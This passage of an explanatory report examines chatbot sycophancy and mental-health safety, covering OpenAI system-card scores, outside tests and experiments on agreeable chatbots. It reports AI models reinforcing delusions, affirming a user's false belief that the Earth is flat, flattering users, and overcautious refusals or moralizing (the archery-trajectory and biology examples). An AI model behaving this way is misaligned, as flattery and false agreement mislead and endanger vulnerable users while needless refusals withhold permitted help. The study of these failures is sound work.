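| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

OpenAI called the fall in Sol's self-harm score statistically significant but released the model anyway. Sol's emotional reliance score also fell, from 98.9% to 96.1%, though OpenAI considered the two models largely comparable on this test. Yet bad replies became about 3.5 times as common, rising from 1.1% to 3.9%. If each reply carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one bad reply in a 20-reply test conversation would rise from 20% to 55%.

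There are sections on the same kind of test in OpenAI's safety reports for the GPT-6 generation, including the October 7 card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The August scores aren't a substitute for results from those models or GPT-6.2.

The cards for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and for GPT-6.1 Terra also cover **MentalHealthBench**, a newer test that OpenAI released for anyone to use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier tests focused on emergencies and left out the far more common conversations about stress, difficult relationships or supporting someone else. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop MentalHealthBench. An automatically generated news item, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), reports that it has 1,215 invented conversations and 5,262 weighted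 criteria, or about four per conversation.

This makes it possible to mark down useless replies as well as dangerous ones. If someone asks how to support a grieving brother, a reply that only gives a hotline number breaks no safety rule but doesn't help. A high score on MentalHealthBench would therefore mean something different from a high score in tests with simulated users, where a chatbot only has to avoid forbidden replies.

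### What independent testers found

The largest outside test of this kind supports OpenAI's claim that newer models are better. Transluce, an organization that studies how AI models behave, published the test on August 31, 2026. It simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania in over 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions from several companies. Transluce then used automatic judges to check the conversations for 14 behaviors that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define.

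The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found almost no cases in which the newer models encouraged or assisted suicide. More of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a dangerous situation as a practical task. For example, recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide.

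OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about real conversations, which made the simulated users more realistic. Transluce signed legal agreements with both companies and with Google DeepMind. It published the template and its transcripts, so outsiders can check the judgments, which they can't do with OpenAI's internal tests.

The study doesn't cover GPT-6, because the newest model in it dates from July 2026. The older models were no longer available in the companies' apps, so Transluce tested them through the API, the connection that software developers use. GPT-4o may have behaved differently in ChatGPT than it did in these tests.

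Transluce found that, for models still available in both places, the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. This suggests that most of the protection has to come from the model's training.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* shows how quickly such results can go out of date. It tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, both in ChatGPT and through the API, and two research assistants graded the replies. When the researchers retested the same API model two months later, its behavior had completely reversed. Test results are hard to rely on if the company can change a model without changing its name.

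### Safeguards around the model

In September 2025, OpenAI also said it was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5 Thinking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI's reason was that these models apply safety guidelines more consistently.

OpenAI's later results don't always support this. The December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 compares fast and reasoning models on OpenAI's hard tests.

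| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 68.4% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 91.5% | 95.5% |

Moving a user with signs of psychosis from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.1 Thinking would have made a bad reply more likely, at least in conversations like those in the test. The small trial by Sterna and colleagues had a similar result: GPT-5.1 Instant recognized a possible mental health problem a week earlier than the reasoning version. Routing can still work, but OpenAI has to choose which model to route users to based on results in these conversations, not general reasoning ability.

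ChatGPT also reminds people to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI's October 2025 post mentions these reminders but gives no evidence that people take the breaks or benefit from them. Because the reminders depend on session length, they also don't appear when a delusional spiral continues across many short chats.

OpenAI has since described an update that helps ChatGPT recognize subtle cues that risk is gradually building. This is a more suitable approach than a timer, because what a person writes is a better sign of danger than how long they have been writing.

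Human review is of limited use to someone who wants help immediately, because ChatGPT can't request it for them, as Allan Brooks discovered.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI makes its most specific promises to parents. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and on August 18, 2026, it announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features for users aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in "limited high-risk situations". With teenagers, ChatGPT shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

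On October 7, 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teens off ChatGPT until it was safe. Its Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 test prompts before and after the launch, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute gets some of its money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, but says it has full control over its results.

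The clearest failure was that no parent received an alert when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), a member of the institute describes conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder that lasted up to an hour. In another conversation, a tester said she needed a plan to "end it". Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspects that the system gives more weight to an account's history than to how serious a message is.

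Waiting for a pattern before alerting parents would reduce false alarms, which could frighten parents and teach teenagers to hide their feelings. But a statement about planning suicide is serious the first time. Parents who have turned on alerts may also assume all is well if they receive none, and watch less closely than parents without alerts.

After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to refer users to help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should have. It fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. It refused explicit sexual roleplay, but still talked like a friend to teens who treated it as a person.

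Teens who sign up as adults may not get even these protections. Since January 2026, OpenAI has used a model to estimate users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss and when they are active. The institute's adult accounts never switched to the teen version over many days of testing, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version doesn't act very differently from the old one. But the institute ran its earlier tests in July and early August, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on August 6. Some of the changes the institute found, including protections that got worse, may therefore come from the new model rather than the teen features. On OpenAI's own test with simulated users, the new model handled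 self-harm worse than its predecessor.

OpenAI's account of how its models treat teenagers is much more favorable. In August 2026, it published its first tests for users under 18 and described the performance of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna as strong. Sol's replies followed the rules 98.7% of the time on self-harm, 92.1% on emotional reliance and 80.8% on eating disorders. The eating disorder score rose from 63.5% with the previous model, while the emotional reliance score fell slightly from 93.7%, a difference OpenAI didn't consider statistically significant.

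Both sets of results can be accurate because they measure different things. OpenAI's test checks whether a reply contains something its rules forbid. A sympathetic reply that never mentions a parent, a doctor or a crisis line might pass that test, but the institute would count it as a missed referral. OpenAI's test also covers only the model, so its scores don't show whether a parent gets an alert or whether the age estimate works.

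OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 in ChatGPT the day the institute published its findings. A better model could fix the missed referrals and the friend-like tone, but it wouldn't fix the alerts or the age estimates, which are separate systems.

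## What agreement does to the people who receive it

Researchers have also run experiments in which they randomly give people a more or less agreeable chatbot and compare the results. Participants discuss everyday matters such as a past quarrel, a political question or how to divide a few dollars, not crises like those in the lawsuits.

### A conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues published the best-known experiments in *Science* in March 2026, along with their comparison of advice from 11 models and from humans. When one person had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans, the top-voted answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o's answer described the intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of trash cans as unfortunate, according to The Decoder.

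The models endorsed the user's conduct in 51% of cases based on Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, including submitting work with a former supervisor's copied signature.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict that someone had posted on Reddit, where users had blamed the poster. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. Everyone then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much agreement changed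 these ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. Even there, people who received agreement felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

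These differences don't show how much of the change came from agreement. If people who got no advice would have rated themselves 4.7 for being right, agreement might raise that to 5.2 and disapproval lower it to 4.2. The gap would be the same if agreement did nothing and disapproval lowered the rating by a full point. Cheng and colleagues say they didn't include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. The live chats also had no outside verdict on who was at fault, so the disapproving chatbot may have persuaded some people to apologize for things they hadn't done wrong.

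A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did use a neutral chatbot. It had 1,099 people use either that chatbot or a sycophantic one to think through conflicts. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams asked different questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but disapproval may well account for some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found.

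Both teams measured what people thought or intended right after the conversation, so their results don't show whether people who said they were willing to apologize later did so.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political conversations, with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. The experiments found that sycophantic chatbots could make people's views more extreme and make people more certain of them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that the chatbots also made people more inclined to see themselves as better than average.

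These effects came from chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) summarizes the research as finding that standard models had no effect on political attitudes. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what exaggerated agreement can do than of what an ordinary chatbot does.

A smaller experiment found no difference in how often people changed their minds. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each of 200 people one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. Each person had short discussions about social media moderation, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. With every version, people changed their opinion rating in 36% to 39% of discussions.

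The accuracy-first version may have made people less sure of themselves. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version. That might be good if they had been overconfident, but these questions have no correct answer to check against. The evidence was also weaker once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

A chatbot can also flatter people while changing their minds. For *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues recruited 616 people in Britain, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for around ten minutes. Before and after, participants rated feminism from 0 (hasn't gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). When GPT-4o was instructed to hold that feminism hadn't gone far enough, it moved people 0.96 points in that direction compared with a group that had no conversation. With the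 opposite instructions, it moved them 0.38 points the other way. Without an assigned position, it moved them 0.37 points toward "not far enough".

GPT-4o was sycophantic in 98% of the conversations without an assigned position and 87% of the others. People who received sycophantic replies had a better experience and felt that the chatbot shared their views, but their opinions didn't change more than other people's. The evidence on opinion change is weak because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy. The margin of error was about half a point, larger than the 0.37-point shift that the researchers could detect elsewhere.

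### Decisions and learning

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favor. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money or estimating a tax bill. In one, they had $3 and could give some of it to a stranger. The gift would double but had a 10% chance of being lost.

Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example toward giving a lot or very little. They then decided either alone or after a conversation of about three minutes with an ordinary or an extra-sycophantic chatbot. If agreement pushes people toward extremes, generous participants should become more generous and cautious ones more cautious, widening the gap between them.

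| Condition | Arguments that supported the user's leaning | Change in the gap between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | −0.22 |
| Extra-sycophantic chatbot | 77% | −0.03 (not significant) |

The changes are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's choices vary. Without a chatbot, the two sides were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the ordinary chatbot closed roughly a fifth of the gap. Few experts expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

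The most likely explanation is that the ordinary chatbot still gave people useful information. More than a third of its arguments went against the user's leaning, and people made smaller errors on problems with a correct answer. They may also have discounted the flattery. If a friend likes every apartment you show them, their praise tells you little, but they can still tell you that one is next to a fire station. The gap closed more among people who used AI at least weekly, which is consistent with users learning to discount flattery.

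The extra-sycophantic chatbot removed nearly all of this benefit, so agreement did affect decisions. But people who used it ended up no further apart than those who received no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann could show this because, unlike Cheng and colleagues, they included a group without a chatbot.

For the other decisions, a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. Someone who feels strongly about giving the stranger all $3 may have good reasons. The decisions had little to do with people's pride or relationships, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that agreement may be more harmful when people's identity is at stake.

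Agreement can also interfere with learning. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) adapted a classic puzzle in which people have to discover a hidden rule. In the original, the rule is that the numbers must rise, and people are told that 2, 4, 6 fits it. Many guess that the rule is even numbers rising by two, then test 8, 10, 12 and learn that this fits too. Testing something like 1, 2, 7 would show them that their guess is too narrow. A chatbot that offers only examples matching the user's guess would make the user more confident without bringing them closer to the rule. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the results suggest that using AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation.

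Naveed and Fain also cite a 2026 experiment in which sycophantic help made it harder for beginners to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. Beginners are probably less able to discount flattery, because they can't easily tell which parts of an answer are information and which are only encouragement.

### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim and colleagues ran one of the few experiments to last longer than a single session. Over three weeks, they had 1,364 Americans use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were meant to have 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

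At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference is small. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The sycophantic group was also somewhat more inclined to seek advice from their chatbot, and was almost as inclined to ask it as to ask close friends and family.

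These two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others, how well understood they felt by them, or how willing they were to admit that their own views might be wrong. Unlike participants in the political experiments, people with the sycophantic chatbot weren't significantly more likely to rate themselves above the average person.

The researchers suggest that people became less satisfied because the chatbot set a high standard for feeling understood. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't control how understood people felt, so they can't rule out other causes.

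The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of ordinary chatbots. The researchers had a second model remove any remaining approval from the neutral version's replies, which could have made that version more reserved than a typical chatbot.

In a separate experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and then imagined taking it to someone close to them. Those with the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood by that person, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. They never had the second conversation, so the experiment shows only what they expected. A sympathetic friend might have the same effect, since people can feel less need to call another friend after a good talk with one.

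### Why users rate agreement highly

The experiments also show why a company may find it hard to sell a less agreeable chatbot.

| Experiment | Chatbots compared | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Agreeing or disapproving | Rated agreeing replies 9–15% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | 54.6% of 500 people chose the sycophantic one after trying all three |
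| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-first or ordinary | Rated the ordinary one higher by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, out of 5 |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra-sycophantic or ordinary | Rated the ordinary one higher by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment, out of 5 |

People tended to rate a chatbot lower when it agreed less than usual, but no higher when it agreed more. Naveed and Fain also found that their two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one, which was already very agreeable. In three standard tests, the ordinary version sided with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of questions, while a model that ignored those views would match them about 50% of the time.

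A company that relied on these ratings would reject the accuracy-first version. Yet when a simulated user repeatedly objected to its answers, that version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, versus 59.6% for the ordinary version. If the company also trained on the ratings, it would teach its next model to agree. The raters hadn't seen those tests, though, so they weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers.

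Better advice can also appeal to people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points, a larger difference than any caused by the extra sycophancy.

Users don't always notice that a chatbot is taking their side. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that labeled replies as human or AI, agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no difference to how right they felt.

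People may notice the bias more easily when they have something to compare it with. In the experiment where 500 people tried all three chatbots, those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Those who chose the sycophantic one tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Many of them seem to have chosen it for company rather than advice. Most ChatGPT users never see a second, more critical answer to compare with the first.

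### Whether the way a chatbot disagrees matters

If people mainly dislike the tone of criticism, a company could keep the criticism and improve the tone. Naveed and Fain couldn't test this, because their accuracy-first chatbot differed in both criticism and tone. Its instructions were to be respectful, but also to be direct, keep its answers short and skip unnecessary praise. People may have found it less respectful because it disagreed with them or because it was curt.

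The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues tested tone separately from approval. Some participants read a reply in a warm, human style and others read one in a neutral, machine-like style, and each style came in an approving and a disapproving version. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's tone is unlikely to undo the effects of sycophancy. The result also suggests that a chatbot can criticize someone warmly without making the criticism less effective.

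Warmth may make criticism easier to trust. People generally trusted the adviser's integrity more when it agreed with them, but the gap was smaller when the replies were warm. This result was barely statistically significant and concerned a single reply about an imagined conflict.

Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that supportive arguments help people accept opposing ones, and found none. They didn't randomize the mix of arguments, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment that did. They also describe research on self-driving cars in which agreement increased trust when it came without flattery. If this also holds for chatbots, they could say plainly when the user is right and leave out the praise.

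Anthropic's 2023 tests with human raters suggest that explaining a correction also helps. But the raters were judging answers to someone else's mistake, which is easier than accepting that you made one yourself.

People may be more open to criticism when they have asked for it. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors. They had to ask a chatbot for feedback at least twice before submitting each email. They added about 15 words on average with the accuracy-first version and 7 with the mildly sycophantic one, so they seem to have acted on the criticism.

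The extra words didn't produce measurably better emails. A language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which chatbot had given the feedback, and all four groups improved by similar amounts, between 0.24 and 0.34 points. But most adults can already write a decent complaint about headphones, so even the best feedback could improve the emails only a little.

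## Why users resist a less agreeable ChatGPT

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new model flattered people much less on OpenAI's tests, but many users wanted the old one back. Tangermann writes in *After Disastrous GPT-5, Sam Altman Pivots to Hyping Up GPT-6* that GPT-5's colder tone surprised people who had hoped for an emotional relationship with the chatbot. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

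Users complained about more than GPT-5's tone. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025) reports that they also found it slower, and that even paying users could send fewer prompts. Some suspected that OpenAI had shortened the answers to save money. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout". It's therefore hard to tell how many people missed GPT-4o's agreeableness and how many were annoyed about losing a familiar product and getting a slower one.

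### From GPT-5 to the end of GPT-4o

| Date | What OpenAI did | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Restored GPT-4o for paying users | Some needed more time to move their work, and preferred its style and warmth |
| August 2025 | Made GPT-5 warmer | Users found it too formal |
| November 12, 2025 | Released GPT-5.1, warmer by default, with more preset styles | AI should be enjoyable to talk to, and tastes differ |
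| December 19, 2025 | Added controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji | To give users more control over how ChatGPT feels |
| February 13, 2026 | Retired GPT-4o | Newer models had improved, and few people still chose it |

For the August update, OpenAI promised "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" or "Great start", and said that its internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the announcement. Futurism objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. The difference is whether the praise depends on the question, since "Good question" means nothing if the chatbot says it every time. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" was appearing in replies where it hadn't before.

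The announcement gave no numbers, and a test can easily miss a small rise in sycophancy. Suppose 5.2% of GPT-5's replies to 500 test messages were sycophantic, and 7.5% of the warmer version's were. The difference wouldn't be statistically significant, even though the second rate is nearly 1.5 times the first.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) illustrates the next increase in warmth with a user who spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 replies that most people probably didn't, because we overestimate how much others notice our mishaps. GPT-5.1 Thinking replies, "no, they didn't," and adds that colleagues probably respected the user for powering through, which it calls resilience. The newer reply is friendlier, but it is also more certain about what the colleagues thought, which neither model could verify.

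OpenAI's safety report for the new models, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), covers emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. On difficult test conversations, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 but better than the August version. Early measurements from live use gave similar results, with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which also had a warmer default tone, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the difficult conversations but better in live use, where the statistical confidence was high. These results don't measure sycophancy, and they don't show that a warmer tone consistently increases reliance.

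When it announced GPT-4o's retirement in January, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This figure understates its popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If one in 20 users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. It would also be 400,000 people if ChatGPT had 400 million users that day. According to OpenAI, business customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April 3, and developers could still use it through the API.

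### What happens to a model trained to be warm

People often soften bad news or tell white lies to spare someone's feelings. A language model trained on their writing may therefore learn to associate warmth with agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on GPT-4o and four open models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

Researchers collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They told GPT-4o to preserve the meaning and factual accuracy, and checked a sample of 50. They then trained each model in the study to imitate the rewritten replies and tested it on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

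The original models got 4% to 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

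The study's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points. The averages are at or below the bottom of that range, so the larger figures presumably come from particular models and tests.

In the researchers' example, a user is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model gently explains that it's a sphere. The warm model expresses sympathy, then agrees that the Earth is flat.

Agreement accounts for only some of the errors, though. The warm models made about 7 extra errors per 100 plain questions, where the user hadn't expressed a belief to agree with. The increase was only about 4 errors larger when the user stated a false belief. The models hadn't generally become less capable, since all but the smallest did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and math. Their shorter replies explained very little of the difference.

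To check whether retraining itself caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models across the tests, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

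This is strong evidence that training for warmth can reduce accuracy. But the rewritten replies used validating language as well as sympathy and an informal style, so the models may have learned to affirm what users said. A model trained on sympathetic replies without validation might have been more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that real users may rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message.

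### Separating tone from agreement

A simple example shows how training for warmth can increase agreement by accident. Suppose a model writes 100 replies to users who are mistaken:

| Tone | Corrects the user | Agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 50 | 10 |
| Warm | 25 | 15 |

The model agrees in 25% of its replies, but in 37.5% of the warm ones. If a developer rewards warmth and ignores accuracy, the model will write more warm replies, and its rate of agreement will rise toward 37.5% even if nobody rewards agreement. If the developer rewards only replies that are both warm and correct, the model learns from the 25 warm corrections instead.

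Ibrahim and colleagues propose the same remedy, along with training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They say it is not yet known whether this can preserve both warmth and accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that a warm chatbot can still push back. In the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, warm disapproval was no less effective than neutral disapproval. In the small trial by Sterna and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI deliberately made warm, recognized a user's growing delusions much earlier than GPT-4o, though the two models differ in much more than tone.

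A better test would compare the same model before and after a change in warmth. OpenAI seems to have done this for GPT-5 in August 2025, but it announced only the conclusion.

### Whether ChatGPT has overcorrected

The best evidence that ChatGPT became preachy comes from OpenAI. In its January 2026 notice about GPT-4o, the company said it was working to address "overly cautious or preachy responses". In March, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reported that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, moralized before answering, or made unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. OpenAI said the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

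Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* mentions complaints about GPT-5.2's tone soon after its release, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) describes a growing number of people who found ChatGPT stiff and overbearing. Such complaints can reveal a problem but don't show how common it is. They can also be hard to interpret. For example, TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that people initially found GPT-5 both robotic and sycophantic compared with GPT-4o.

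OpenAI's admission is stronger evidence than a Reddit post, but the company was also promoting a replacement. It reported that GPT-5.3 Instant reduced factual errors by 26.8% on high-stakes questions when using the web, but it didn't publish a rate for preachiness, only pairs of replies.

In one pair, a user asks for help calculating an arrow's trajectory over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant first explains at length that it can't help anyone hit a real target, while GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the arrow's speed and weight and starts on the physics. In another pair, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant begins by assuring them that they're "not broken".

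The archery reply is too cautious about weapons, and the dating reply offers unrequested comfort, which is closer to sycophancy than to overcorrection. Neither shows ChatGPT arguing with someone who is right. GPT-5.3 Instant drops the irritating opening line from the dating reply but still flatters the user, later suggesting that dating in San Francisco is harder for "high-quality people", such as the thoughtful and emotionally deep.

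GPT-6 Sol's more frequent refusals of harmless biology questions also don't show whether ChatGPT has become argumentative, because a model can refuse too many requests without disputing what users say. Only a paired test, which includes users who are right, could show this.

OpenAI came closest to admitting that ChatGPT was stubborn in the June 24, 2026, entry of its *ChatGPT release notes*. According to the entry, GPT-5.5 Instant should, after an update, adapt when users add constraints, clarify what they mean or object to an answer, "instead of repeating its original approach". This is an improvement if the user has a good point, but not if the user merely insists. The entry doesn't distinguish between these cases or give any measurements.

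### Support, engagement and choice

Some people who wanted GPT-4o back told OpenAI that they used it to come up with creative ideas and liked its warmth. Neither reason depends on false beliefs. Enthusiasm is useful in brainstorming, where a bad idea can lead to a good one and people can judge the results later. A lonely person may just want a kind reply. Some users had become attached to the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that losing it would be frustrating.

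The lawsuits over GPT-4o don't show that users who felt supported by it were wrong about their own experience. But people who feel supported can't always tell whether the support was deserved, especially if they rarely hear another view. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warns that a warmer chatbot could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people, even if it improves the experience for others.

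Critics are concerned about OpenAI's incentives. Tech Policy Press argues that agreeableness makes business sense because people like assistants that share their views, while thinking through a challenge to their beliefs takes effort. OpenAI saw this preference in its live trial, where users seemed to like the faulty GPT-4o update. In 2026, the company also extended advertising on its free and cheapest plans to several more countries, which gives it another reason to want people to keep talking.

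ChatGPT's habit of ending answers with teasers such as "You'll never believe…" looks like an attempt to keep users engaged, and TechRadar called it clickbait-style phrasing designed to prolong the conversation. However, OpenAI reduced these teasers in March 2026, and it retired GPT-4o despite users' protests. OpenAI has an incentive to let ChatGPT flatter users, but that doesn't prove it did so deliberately.

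OpenAI has responded to these conflicting demands by letting people choose ChatGPT's style. After the 2025 rollback, OpenAI wrote that a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. In November, Fidji Simo, its head of applications, put the number at more than 800 million and said the company was "well past the point of one-size-fits-all", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer*. GPT-5.1 came with eight styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. OpenAI dropped Nerdy the following March.

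### What a tone setting should change

A user might think that a 50% loss followed by a 50% gain puts them back where they started. In the Friendly style, ChatGPT might write, "It's an easy mistake to make, but you're still down 25%. Your $10,000 fell to $5,000, and a 50% gain only brings that to $7,500." In the Efficient style, it could write, "No, you're down 25%. You have $7,500 of your original $10,000." The user learns the same thing from both. If the friendly version left out the loss, the setting would have changed the answer, which would break the Model Spec's rule that facts shouldn't depend on what the user wants to hear.

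People who turn off corrections can't know what they are giving up, because they don't know which of their beliefs are false. This weakens the argument that adults should be free to choose an agreeable chatbot, just as they choose their friends. Users also choose a style in advance, and OpenAI applies it to every chat, including those already under way. Someone might pick a gentle style for chatting about their novel and still have it on six months later, when they ask about stopping a medication.

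Users can reasonably ask ChatGPT to change some of the substance of its answers when they know what they will miss. A writer can tell it to ignore spelling until the draft is finished, and a student can ask it to defend a position they want to practice arguing against. Requests to change its political outlook are harder to judge. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that ChatGPT should start from a middle position but that users should be able to "push it pretty far", for example by asking it to be "super woke". A user who asks for that knows they are getting one perspective on contested values, but they haven't agreed to be given false statistics that support it.

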